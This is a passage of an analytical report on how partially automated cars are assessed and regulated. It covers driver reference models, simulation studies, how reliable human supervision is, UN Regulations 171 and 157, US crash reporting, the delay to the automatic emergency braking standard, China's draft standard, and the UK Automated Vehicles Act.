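Reference driver models simulate what a good human driver would do in a given situation, so engineers can use them to judge whether an automated car should have avoided a particular crash. Average injury rates can't be used for this. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, UN Regulation 157 provides two models to separate preventable events, in which the system must avoid a crash, from the rest. They apply when another car cuts in, when a car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle, and when a car ahead brakes.

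Both models are meant to represent a "competent and careful" human driver. The first follows fixed rules. When a car in the next lane moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. It then brakes at 7.6 m/s², but only if the time to collision is below two seconds. The second uses fuzzy logic, which grades a threat on a scale instead of applying a single threshold. It predicts both cars' paths and brakes more gently for milder threats.

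*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large US naturalistic driving study. In each, a car cut in and an undistracted driver braked in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking from the reconstructed event, kept the driver's car at constant speed and let each model take over. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

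| | Fixed-rule model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Median timing against the real driver | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The fixed-rule model brakes too late in fast cut-ins because its reaction time is the same however fast the other car moves sideways. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide starts from the centre of a 3.5-metre lane and moves across at 1 m/s. By the time the model driver brakes, the car is about 0.7 metres into the model driver's lane. At 2 m/s, it is 1.8 metres in, which is its full width. All three crashes happened in cut-ins with high sideways speed. Real drivers respond faster to urgent threats, as the section on models described, but neither model accounts for urgency.

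The fuzzy model has the opposite problem and can brake too early. It braked more than two seconds before the human in five events, and once for a car two lanes away. It could therefore label a crash preventable when even a careful human would have had no reason to brake so early, setting too strict a standard for the automated car. The fixed-rule model is more worrying, because a system could match it and still crash where ordinary drivers don't.

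The sample favours the human drivers because it includes only near-crashes, which leaves out drivers who failed to avoid a crash. This probably explains little of the difference, because only three of the 685 events the researchers started with were crashes. A more serious limit is that the study covers only cut-ins. Olleja and colleagues had too few recordings of the car ahead leaving the lane, which is the relevant event for the stopped-vehicle case.

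Engineers improving a driver model must also decide whom it should represent. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risk in time and "competent" as skill in critical situations, and notes that an overly careful driver obstructs traffic. Waymo's reference driver is sober and always has its eyes on the conflict, so it sets a higher bar than the average motorist. However, the response-time formula that Waymo's researchers published (see the section on models) is based on only 36 events.

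Weber, Eckstein and colleagues expect that extending such models to all relevant scenarios will take a tremendous effort. In *Towards Modeling Driver Performance Within Crash-Relevant Scenarios*, they modeled how 24 people in a simulator responded to one scenario, a vehicle crossing from the right. The model roughly reproduced the crash frequency in the experiment, but this is a weak test because they had fitted it to the same data. An EU project called BERTHA has developed new models meant to represent the diversity of human drivers (Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026)).

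### Simulated traffic with fallible humans

A company can't drive hundreds of millions of miles before release to prove that its system is safer than people. Werling and colleagues call this the "approval trap". They propose measuring how often each part fails and calculating the failure rate of the whole system from those results. In their example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If their failures are independent, the combined system misses about 11 pedestrians in a million. Showing this by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters.

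The benefit of redundancy depends on the sensors failing independently. If darkness or spray blinded all three sensors together in just one encounter in 10,000, the miss rate would be ten times higher. The benefit also disappears in a design like the Mach-E's, where AEB needs high confidence from both radar and camera, so a miss by either sensor is enough to prevent braking.

Engineers can use simulation to test an automated car in traffic with human drivers who make mistakes. *Prospective safety assessment of highly automated driving functions using stochastic traffic simulation*, an early BMW study by Wang, Fahrenkrog and colleagues, gave each simulated driver a random pattern of glances, decisions and response times. In one scenario, three cars with either human or automated drivers approached an obstacle in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway. Over 40,000 runs, the chance of these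 cars staying crash-free was 29.9% with human drivers and 58.2% with automation. When cars approached the end of a traffic jam, automation cut crashes by 28% to 49%, depending on conditions.

This is weaker evidence for the stopped-vehicle case than it looks, because Wang and colleagues assumed that the automated cars perceive everything in view, continuously and simultaneously. The simulation therefore shows the benefit of constant attention and quick decisions once the car has detected the obstacle, but the case has to establish whether the car would detect it. Oddly, the automated cars did worse with 250 metres of visibility than with 125 (56.5% against 59.9%), although the paper's text says that better visibility helped.

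Simulation can also reveal harm to other road users. Wang and colleagues name two side effects: drivers cut in closely because they expect automated cars to give way, and cars behind run into automated cars that brake hard. At 70 mph, a driver who moves into the middle of a two-second gap leaves the automated car a gap of about 0.9 seconds. By the collision condition, the automated car is safe only if it reacts within that time or quickly restores the distance.

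Short simulations of one hazard miss most cut-ins, because the automated car's cautious driving prompts other drivers to cut in long before any emergency. Wang and colleagues therefore also propose a virtual field test, in which many cars drive a long stretch of road and conflicts arise without being scripted. The two experiments they report, however, are short simulations of one hazard.

All of this depends on realistic simulated humans, whose errors need the heavy tail described in the section on models. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) trained a published driver model on 3,279 real lane changes, then put it back into the same situations. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of them. Olleja found in his thesis that crashes generated from recordings of uneventful driving and near-crashes can be milder than real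 ones, which distorts the estimated benefit of a system. A simulation should reproduce the known number and severity of human crashes before anyone uses it to predict a machine's crashes.

### When the driver is the safety mechanism

Werling and colleagues say that the driver's presence removes most of these difficulties at Levels 0 to 2. The carmaker limits how hard the car can steer and brake by itself, so no fault can overwhelm the driver. The driver can then most likely handle the remaining failures, such as a slow drift out of the lane, and field tests can show that these are rare enough. Their example of an acceptable rate is one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours.

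This is a good argument for failures that the driver can feel. But someone who uses the system for an hour a day would meet such a failure about once in three years, and would have to be ready for it. According to *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023), a safety case can rely on a supervisor only if the failures are of a kind that people can supervise. A supervisor is poorly placed to catch a missed stopped vehicle, because the car carries on as before. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) similarly objects that the definition of Level 2 leaves the driver to decide when to disengage the system, although much of what the automation is doing is hidden.

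Manufacturers can point to controllability tests, in which ordinary drivers experience a staged failure. ISO 26262's guidance puts an event in class C1 if at least 99% of drivers can avoid harm, in C2 if at least 90% can, and in C3 otherwise. Confirming C1 with 95% confidence takes about 300 drivers who all pass the test, and confirming C2 takes 29. All 18 drivers passed BMW's motorway test, but that was too few to confirm even C2. In Victor and colleagues' experiment, 72% of drivers avoided the object, which is well inside C3. In the worked rating above, moving from C1 to C3 raises the function from no special safety requirements to ASIL B.

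The other reply is that driver monitoring keeps drivers attentive, so results from attentive drivers are the right ones to use. But monitoring can't make drivers perform better than attentive drivers do. Suppose drivers are distracted a third of the time and always fail when distracted, while attentive drivers fail 28% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 52%, and a perfect monitor would reduce it only to 28%. Real monitors are imperfect, as Ford's was in the San Antonio crash. Stricter alerts also have a drawback because, as Olleja notes, drivers ignore or switch off warnings that seem excessive.

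Crash records don't show that cars with Level 2 systems crash more than similar cars without them. This favours the manufacturers, since drivers may supervise these systems better on the road than in staged tests. But the records contain few crashes and group all motorway hazards together. They are evidence against a large overall increase in risk, but they provide little evidence about stopped vehicles at night.

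Shinde and colleagues propose a useful practice for driverless cars, which must bring themselves to a safe stop when something fails. For each set of conditions, engineers would record both the fallback ability the car is designed to have and the ability shown in tests, and restrict the system wherever the test results fall short. The same practice could apply when a human driver is the fallback. A carmaker that rates the system's failure to detect a vehicle as easily controllable by the driver would have to show this separately for day and night, and for each range of speeds, using drivers who did not expect the failure.

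When the evidence is insufficient, changing the product may help more than running more driver tests. Werling and colleagues say that redefining the product to make a hazard rarer or milder usually reduces risk the most. BMW's Level 3 system works only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). At that speed a car needs about 57 feet to stop, compared with 185 feet at 70 mph, and the IIHS tests show that good AEB systems can stop for a stationary car. A Level 2 assistant with a similar limit would depend far less on its driver, but it would no longer work at the speeds most people buy one for.

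## Legal rules for partial automation

The engineering standards that cover a whole safety argument exclude Level 2 systems, which rely on the driver, so the law determines whether carmakers have to prove anything about them. Countries in Europe and elsewhere that apply UN vehicle regulations require type approval, in which a government authority checks a new type of car before it can be sold. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, none of which sets a minimum performance for Level 2. The government intervenes later if it finds a defect.

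Under both approaches, the driver is responsible for the driving at Level 2. That changes at Level 3, where the driver may look away.

| Rules | Proof before sale | Duties after sale | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Audit, track tests and road tests | Report serious crashes, and usage figures every year | The driver |
| United States (Level 2) | None specific to Level 2 | Report serious crashes and recall defective cars | The driver, though juries can also blame the carmaker |
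| UN Regulation 157 (Level 3) | Audit and tests of a car that drives unsupervised | Report on safety in use | National law decides |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Level 3 and above) | Government authorisation | Answer to a regulator that can fine the company or suspend the authorisation | The authorised company, until the person has to take over |

### What UN Regulation 171 demands before sale

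The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) runs the forum that writes UN vehicle regulations. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) came into force on 22 September 2024 and covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. According to *UN R171* (2025), a page on the vehicle rules tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, 61 parties apply the regulation. The United States and Canada do not. The European Union added the regulation to its vehicle safety law from September 2025, according to NQA's *EU Regulation 2025/1122* (2025).

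A carmaker applies to the approval authority of one country. The authority audits the carmaker's documents and safety management, and tests the car on a track and on public roads. The carmaker may add simulations if it can show they are credible. Other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval.

The regulation deals with silent failures through the audit. The carmaker must list the system's boundaries, meaning the conditions beyond which it is not designed to help, and state which the car can detect. For each boundary the car can't detect, the carmaker must convince the authority that this does not make the system unsafe. When the car detects that it has crossed a boundary, it must tell the driver at once and end its assistance in a controllable way.

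Whether a system must switch to standby can depend on which limits the carmaker declares as boundaries. Above 65 mph, Ford's ACC does not slow for vehicles it has never detected moving. The car measures its own speed, so if Ford declared this limit as a boundary of the whole feature, the system would have to switch to standby above 65 mph. If Ford instead described it as an ordinary limit on detection, the system could keep running, provided that the authority accepted Ford's explanation of why that was safe.

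UNECE uses "shall" for what a system must always do and "shall aim to" for what it may sometimes fail to do. A system that detects a risk of collision "shall aim to" avoid the crash or make it less severe. The main text sets no maximum for the share of hazards the system may miss (q in the model of a supervised machine) or for how often drivers may fail to step in (f). The carmaker must keep failures controllable, taking into account the driver's potential reaction time in the situation. Drivers in staged failures ranged from always coping to never coping, so the authority has a lot of room to judge whether failures are controllable.

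Some requirements are firmer. The car must have AEB, and the Level 2 system must not suppress it. The system may activate only if the car's other safety systems are working. This appears to rule out driving hands-free with AEB switched off, which the Mach-E allows.

### Warnings, speed and following distance

The regulation requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. For gaze, it sets a deadline for each step.

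| Seconds since the driver looked away | Required step | Distance covered at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Request to look at the road | 510 feet |
| 8 | Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 820 feet |
| 13 | Instruction to take control at once | 1,330 feet |
| 18 | Car starts to bring itself to a safe stop | 1,850 feet |

The limits on taking hands off the wheel are looser. When a driver lets go, the system has five seconds to request that they hold the wheel again, or ten if it can confirm that they are watching the road. If the car starts to stop itself more than once because the driver does not respond, the carmaker must have a way to disable the system for the rest of the trip.

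It is unclear whether these rules would have helped in the two fatal Ford crashes. In San Antonio, the driver's longest recorded glance at the centre screen lasted 1.6 seconds, so the five-second limit would not have triggered an alert. Carmakers must also have a strategy for repeated short glances, such as requiring a longer look at the road before the timer resets, but the regulation leaves the details to them and sets a minimum look of only 0.2 seconds, the same as Ford's. In Philadelphia, the monitor registered a look at a raised phone as a look at the road, and the regulation's main text doesn't specifically require systems to detect an object in the line of sight. UNECE also acknowledges that current monitoring can't directly assess whether a driver who is looking ahead is paying attention.

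The speed rules would probably have made more difference in Philadelphia. Ford lets drivers set its speed-limiting function to go up to 20 mph over the limit, but Regulation 171 forbids any default offset. It also requires the system to lower its maximum speed when the limit drops. If the car had slowed even to 55 mph, the outdated limit in its map, the sober driver in the earlier calculation would have hit the Hyundai at about 30 mph instead of 64. However, a carmaker may let drivers reject the lower speed, and drivers can set a higher one themselves and get only a visual signal.

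The following-distance rule is even weaker. A car satisfies it by displaying the gap setting or by telling the driver once per trip that the setting is below two seconds. No minimum gap applies, even though gap length largely determines whether quick, uniform reactions prevent a crash.

### Reports after sale

Carmakers must report to the authority any crash they learn of in which the system was on, or had been on within the previous five seconds, if someone needed medical help or an airbag or similar device deployed. They must then investigate whether the system contributed. The US order uses a 30-second window, so it covers more crashes in which the driver took over shortly beforehand.

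The yearly report must include the number of cars with the system, the distance they drove with it active, the crashes the company knows of, and how often drivers failed to respond to warnings. This improves on the US rules, because US data do not include the distance driven with the system active. However, companies do not have to split the distance by road type, light or weather, so crash rates from the European reports would have the motorway bias described in the section on crash and insurance records.

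Carmakers can report only the crashes they know about. The reports go to the approval authorities, and the regulation does not require anyone to publish them. In 2025 the UN forum voted 41 to 0 to adopt guidance on how authorities can share incident information through a common database.

### The 2025 and 2026 amendments

The original regulation distinguished three kinds of manoeuvre, such as lane changes: those the driver commands, those the system proposes and the driver confirms, and system-initiated ones, which the car carries out unless the driver stops it. It left the requirements for system-initiated manoeuvres blank and kept the rule that drivers must hold the wheel.

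Two sets of amendments have since changed this.

| Version | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Driver-commanded and driver-confirmed manoeuvres, with hands on the wheel | In force since 22 September 2024 |
| 01 series | System-initiated manoeuvres, driving without hands-on requests, and string stability | In force since 26 September 2025 |
| 02 series | System-initiated manoeuvres with hands off on motorways, and with hands on elsewhere | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force |

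The entries for the 01 series come from GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) and a United Nations notice (2025). The regulation's string stability requirement addresses the problem in the convoy experiments, where commercial ACC amplified small dips in speed.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of the 02 series at the forum's meeting of 23 to 26 June. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains that an amendment takes effect unless enough countries object within six months of receiving it, so the 02 series can't take effect before late December 2026.

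The UN working group has also proposed extending hands-off driving under the 01 series to "highway-like" roads, at up to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between directions and no level crossings or junctions. The proposal was due for a vote in November 2026 and, if passed, would take effect in May 2027 at the earliest.

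Hands-off driving reached European roads before the UN rules did. In 2024 the EU exempted Ford and BMW from its hands-on requirement, according to Mütze. It is less clear which cars have since received approval under Regulation 171. The approval number marked on each approved car begins with the version of the rules, and 00 refers to the original text. Germany, the Netherlands and the UK have argued that hands-free features should have to meet the 01 series or later, because that series added the necessary safety requirements (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025)).

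### Is the driver still assisting, or being assisted?

Norway's representative welcomed the stricter driver monitoring in the 2026 changes but warned that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). The concern is about the driver's role. When the system initiates a lane change that the driver can only veto, the driver's task shifts from looking before confirming it to noticing that it is wrong in time to stop it.

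The original text already called for three seconds' notice of a system-initiated manoeuvre where possible. About a third of drivers need longer than that to make their first steering or braking input, according to the takeover figures in the section on track and simulator tests. Those experiments mostly tested Level 3, where drivers are allowed to look away, so a monitored Level 2 driver should be quicker.

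In January 2026, China and Norway asked the UN working group whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough. The head of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems in the previous one. The chair of the working group said that every regulation is expected to improve safety and invited countries to send data.

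That reply did not answer the question. The 01 series had been binding for less than four months, so no car approved under it could have produced a full yearly report. UNECE built a monitoring programme into Regulation 171 but approved the next extension before the programme could have shown how the previous one worked.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) opposes the extension. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) argues that more capable systems make drivers less attentive, that drivers can watch the road without thinking about it, and that they remain fully responsible for whatever the car does. ETSC also objects that the EU, unlike the US, has no central agency to collect crash reports, and it wants an EU road safety agency that can investigate crashes independently.

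In 2024, Mütze argued more broadly for prohibiting hands-off driving and routine system-initiated manoeuvres at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe. He pointed out that Level 3 could offer the same comfort without human supervision. He added that if frequent failures keep Level 2 drivers alert, supervision works best when the system works badly. UNECE accepts part of this argument in its introduction to the regulation, where it warns that drivers supervise less as a system gets better.

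The European Commission defends the package of rules by saying that it fits EU policy on safety and automation, helps carmakers compete and keeps the market uniform, but the Commission gives no estimate of the effect on crashes. Germany, the Netherlands and the UK also defend the amendments, arguing on technical grounds that they add the safeguards hands-free driving needs.

Some evidence supports the technical argument. The Volvo trial suggested that a hand on the wheel is a poor sign of attention, so replacing a check on hands with a good check on gaze could make drivers safer. But drivers need about 0.3 seconds to get their hands back to the wheel, and a car at 70 mph travels 31 feet in that time.

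The case for a ban is not proven either. Crash records show no large increase in risk from Level 2, although they mostly cover older, hands-on systems. But human supervision is an unreliable safeguard, so it seems reasonable to ask those who want to extend the systems' role to show that drivers supervise them adequately. The yearly reports could have provided some of that evidence if the UN forum had waited for them.

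The rules for lane changes have to be detailed. The original Regulation 171 requires the system to check that a car approaching from behind would not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least as far back as the distance the assisted car covers in one second. It assumes that the other driver begins to brake 0.4 seconds after the assisted car starts to cross the line, provided the assisted car has already been visibly moving sideways for a second. With the assisted car at 100 km/h and the other at 130 km/h, the cars must start at least about 43 metres apart. If the other driver reacts a full second later than assumed, the cars still end up about 20 metres apart.

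The rule protects less well when the sensors detect no car. The system must then assume that a car is just beyond their range, travelling at the speed limit or at 130 km/h, whichever is lower. On a German motorway without a speed limit, the undetected car might be doing 200 km/h. If the sensors reach only 43 metres, the driver of that car would have to brake at about 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can manage. In 2025 the UN forum adopted a tighter condition for Level 3 systems, an amendment to Regulation 157 that limits regular lane changes to roads on which the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025)).

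### The United States: defects, reports and state laws

A US carmaker can release a hands-free Level 2 system, or change it with a software update, without government approval. Evidence about the system's safety therefore accumulates on public roads, and NHTSA learns from it only if it finds out about crashes.

Its main tool for that is the 2021 reporting order, whose gaps the section on crash investigations described. An amendment in June 2025 narrowed the order and gave carmakers five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle was towed, but must still report one that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. This removes many minor crashes from the data, which makes the remaining reports easier to interpret. But counts from before and after the change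 are not comparable, so a drop in reported Level 2 crashes after June 2025 would not by itself show that the systems had improved.

The safety board's 2026 recommendations would move the US closer to the UN approach. It is unclear how the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford replied. The AEB proposal NHTSA published in November addresses none of the six recommendations.

Since 2023, California has prohibited carmakers and dealers from naming or advertising a Level 2 feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car drives itself. In a separate case, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding against Tesla but delayed suspending its sales licence to give the company time to comply. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla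 had complied, partly by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing in the state.

This kind of action can correct buyers' beliefs about a car, which matters because a supervisor who thinks the car drives itself has little reason to watch. It can't do much about drivers like those in Victor and colleagues' experiment, who crashed although the researchers had told them about the system's limits.

State law also determines who pays after a crash and who can be prosecuted. Prosecutors charged the driver in the Philadelphia crash with homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence, and the driver in Katy faces a manslaughter charge. A carmaker can also be liable when the driver is at fault. In a 2019 crash in Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot killed a young woman after its driver reached for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on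 Tesla, and the company's share of the damages came to about $243 million, most of it punitive.

The driver is responsible for the driving, but the carmaker can still be liable for a defective product, so ETSC's claim that the driver remains fully responsible is too strong if it refers to every legal consequence. A new EU product liability directive will make the carmaker's liability easier to prove for products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and courts may presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove.

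### The delayed braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 is the only US performance standard directly relevant to the stopped-vehicle problem. It requires forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking that work at up to 90 mph and avoid collisions with vehicles and pedestrians in a set of tests. It applies to nearly all new cars, whether or not a Level 2 system is steering.

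On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for large carmakers, and from September 2030 to September 2032 for small ones. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* calls the change an extension, but the 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final rule. The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication to comment.

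NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says that the technology has not progressed as much as expected. The agency cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. It also asks for data on false braking and on whether the standard is practicable at all. Because these questions concern more than the date, the final rule could also change the requirements.

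The test results are believable because they match the track tests in the dark and Ford's statement about what its AEB can do at motorway speed. False braking is also a fair concern, since carmakers may have to lower the confidence threshold to detect more dark, stationary cars. The finding that today's AEB cars are not hit from behind more often comes from systems with high thresholds, so it is weak evidence about more sensitive ones.

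Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. In a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), the group says the decision is hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the deployment of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. However, Waymo's driverless cars carry laser scanners that most private cars lack, so their performance does not show that a radar and a camera can meet the standard.

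A better objection is that the deadline was still nearly three years away. Carmakers improved quickly once IIHS began to rate their systems at 43 mph, and a firm date gives them a reason to do the same at higher speeds. But carmakers choose sensors years before a model goes on sale, and a company that expects to miss the deadline may rush out a system that brakes for shadows.

When NHTSA issued the standard in 2024, it expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year once every vehicle on the road complied. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, and about 280 million are on the road, so two model years make up about 11% of the fleet. If none of those vehicles met the standard, the delay would lead to roughly 40 more deaths a year for as long as they stayed in use. The real figure should be lower, because some carmakers would meet the standard early.

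The standard could also make crashes like the two Ford ones, at 72 and 75 mph, less severe. It requires AEB to work at those speeds, although it does not require the car to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle. In the NTSB's example in the first section, even late braking nearly halved the impact speed.

### China

China plans a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which it calls combined driver assistance. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft in September 2025 and proposed to apply it from 2027. The draft sorts systems into those that keep to one lane, those that can change lanes and those that follow a navigation route. It requires driver monitoring and, much like the UN approach, combines track tests, road tests and a review of documents.

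The standard was still in development in January 2026, when China's representative questioned the pace of the UN amendments. It is unclear whether the ministry has since issued the final version. A separate standard for automated driving is easily confused with this one. 王 (2026) reported in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that the separate standard was fully drafted and awaiting approval in June.

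Chinese regulators have reason to hurry, because more than 60% of new cars in the country already have advanced driver assistance, according to 王. After a fatal crash of a Xiaomi car in March 2025, the ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what their systems could do. China's limits could also differ from Europe's. The Chinese expert told the UN group in May 2026 that the concept of a highway-like road does not fit the country's road classification, so a feature designed for such roads in Europe may need a new definition of where it can work in China.

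### Where responsibility shifts

At Level 3, the rules require the car to handle the road by itself until the human takes over. UN Regulation 157, which dates from 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways. It originally applied at up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so engineers need the models of a "competent and careful" driver described in the previous section.

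When the system nears its limits, it asks the driver to take over, and it must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds from the first request before it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which it slows to a stop with the hazard lights on, braking at no more than 4 m/s² in ordinary cases. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds and needs about 160 more to stop. If the end of the permitted road is known in advance, the request must therefore come at least 520 metres before it. In a sudden emergency, the system must brake or steer without waiting for the driver to respond.

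The driver must still stay in the seat, belted and available to take over, and the car has to check this. It can judge availability from blinks or head movements, for instance. A driver who falls asleep gets a warning, then a request to take over, and if there is still no response, the car stops.

A Level 2 car under Regulation 171 also stops itself if the driver stays unresponsive, so the two sequences look alike from the driver's seat. But a Level 3 car has to deal with a stationary vehicle ahead throughout the ten seconds in which it waits for the driver. A Level 2 car need not be able to do so during the 18 seconds before it has to start its stop, because the driver is supposed to be watching.

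Regulation 157 sets technical requirements for cars, while national laws decide who is liable. The UK has one of the clearest of these laws. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately. This definition excludes Level 2, however capable the software is.

To authorise a vehicle, the government must be satisfied that it can drive itself safely and legally. Under the Act, the safety principles used to judge this must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the government can fine the company or suspend the vehicle's authorisation. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, can't be prosecuted for how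 the car drives itself, such as for speeding or running a red light.

That protection ends when the person takes control or when the transition period after a request to do so runs out. They then have the ordinary duties of a driver, although the car must still be able to deal safely with someone who does not respond. Even while the car is driving itself, they remain responsible for such things as insurance and passengers' seat belts. If the car injures someone while driving itself, a 2018 law makes the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer, so the victim does not have to prove a software defect to be compensated.

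The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle that is not authorised as self-driving in a way that could lead people to think it drives itself. The government planned to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

In June 2026 the UN forum also adopted a general regulation for automated driving systems, based on a safety case and an audited safety management system (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It is due to take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). A parallel text covers countries such as the US and China, which would apply it through their own rulemaking (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The new rules do not cover assisted systems (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving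 cars*).

These rules give carmakers a reason to stay at Level 2. A company that calls its system Level 3 must show that the car can drive without supervision and, in the UK, accept responsibility for how it drives. If it calls a very similar system Level 2, the driver keeps most of that responsibility and the company has less to prove. The 2026 amendments to Regulation 171 let Level 2 systems do more without shifting any responsibility for driving to the carmaker, so the gap between the car's abilities and the carmaker's obligations can grow with each release.
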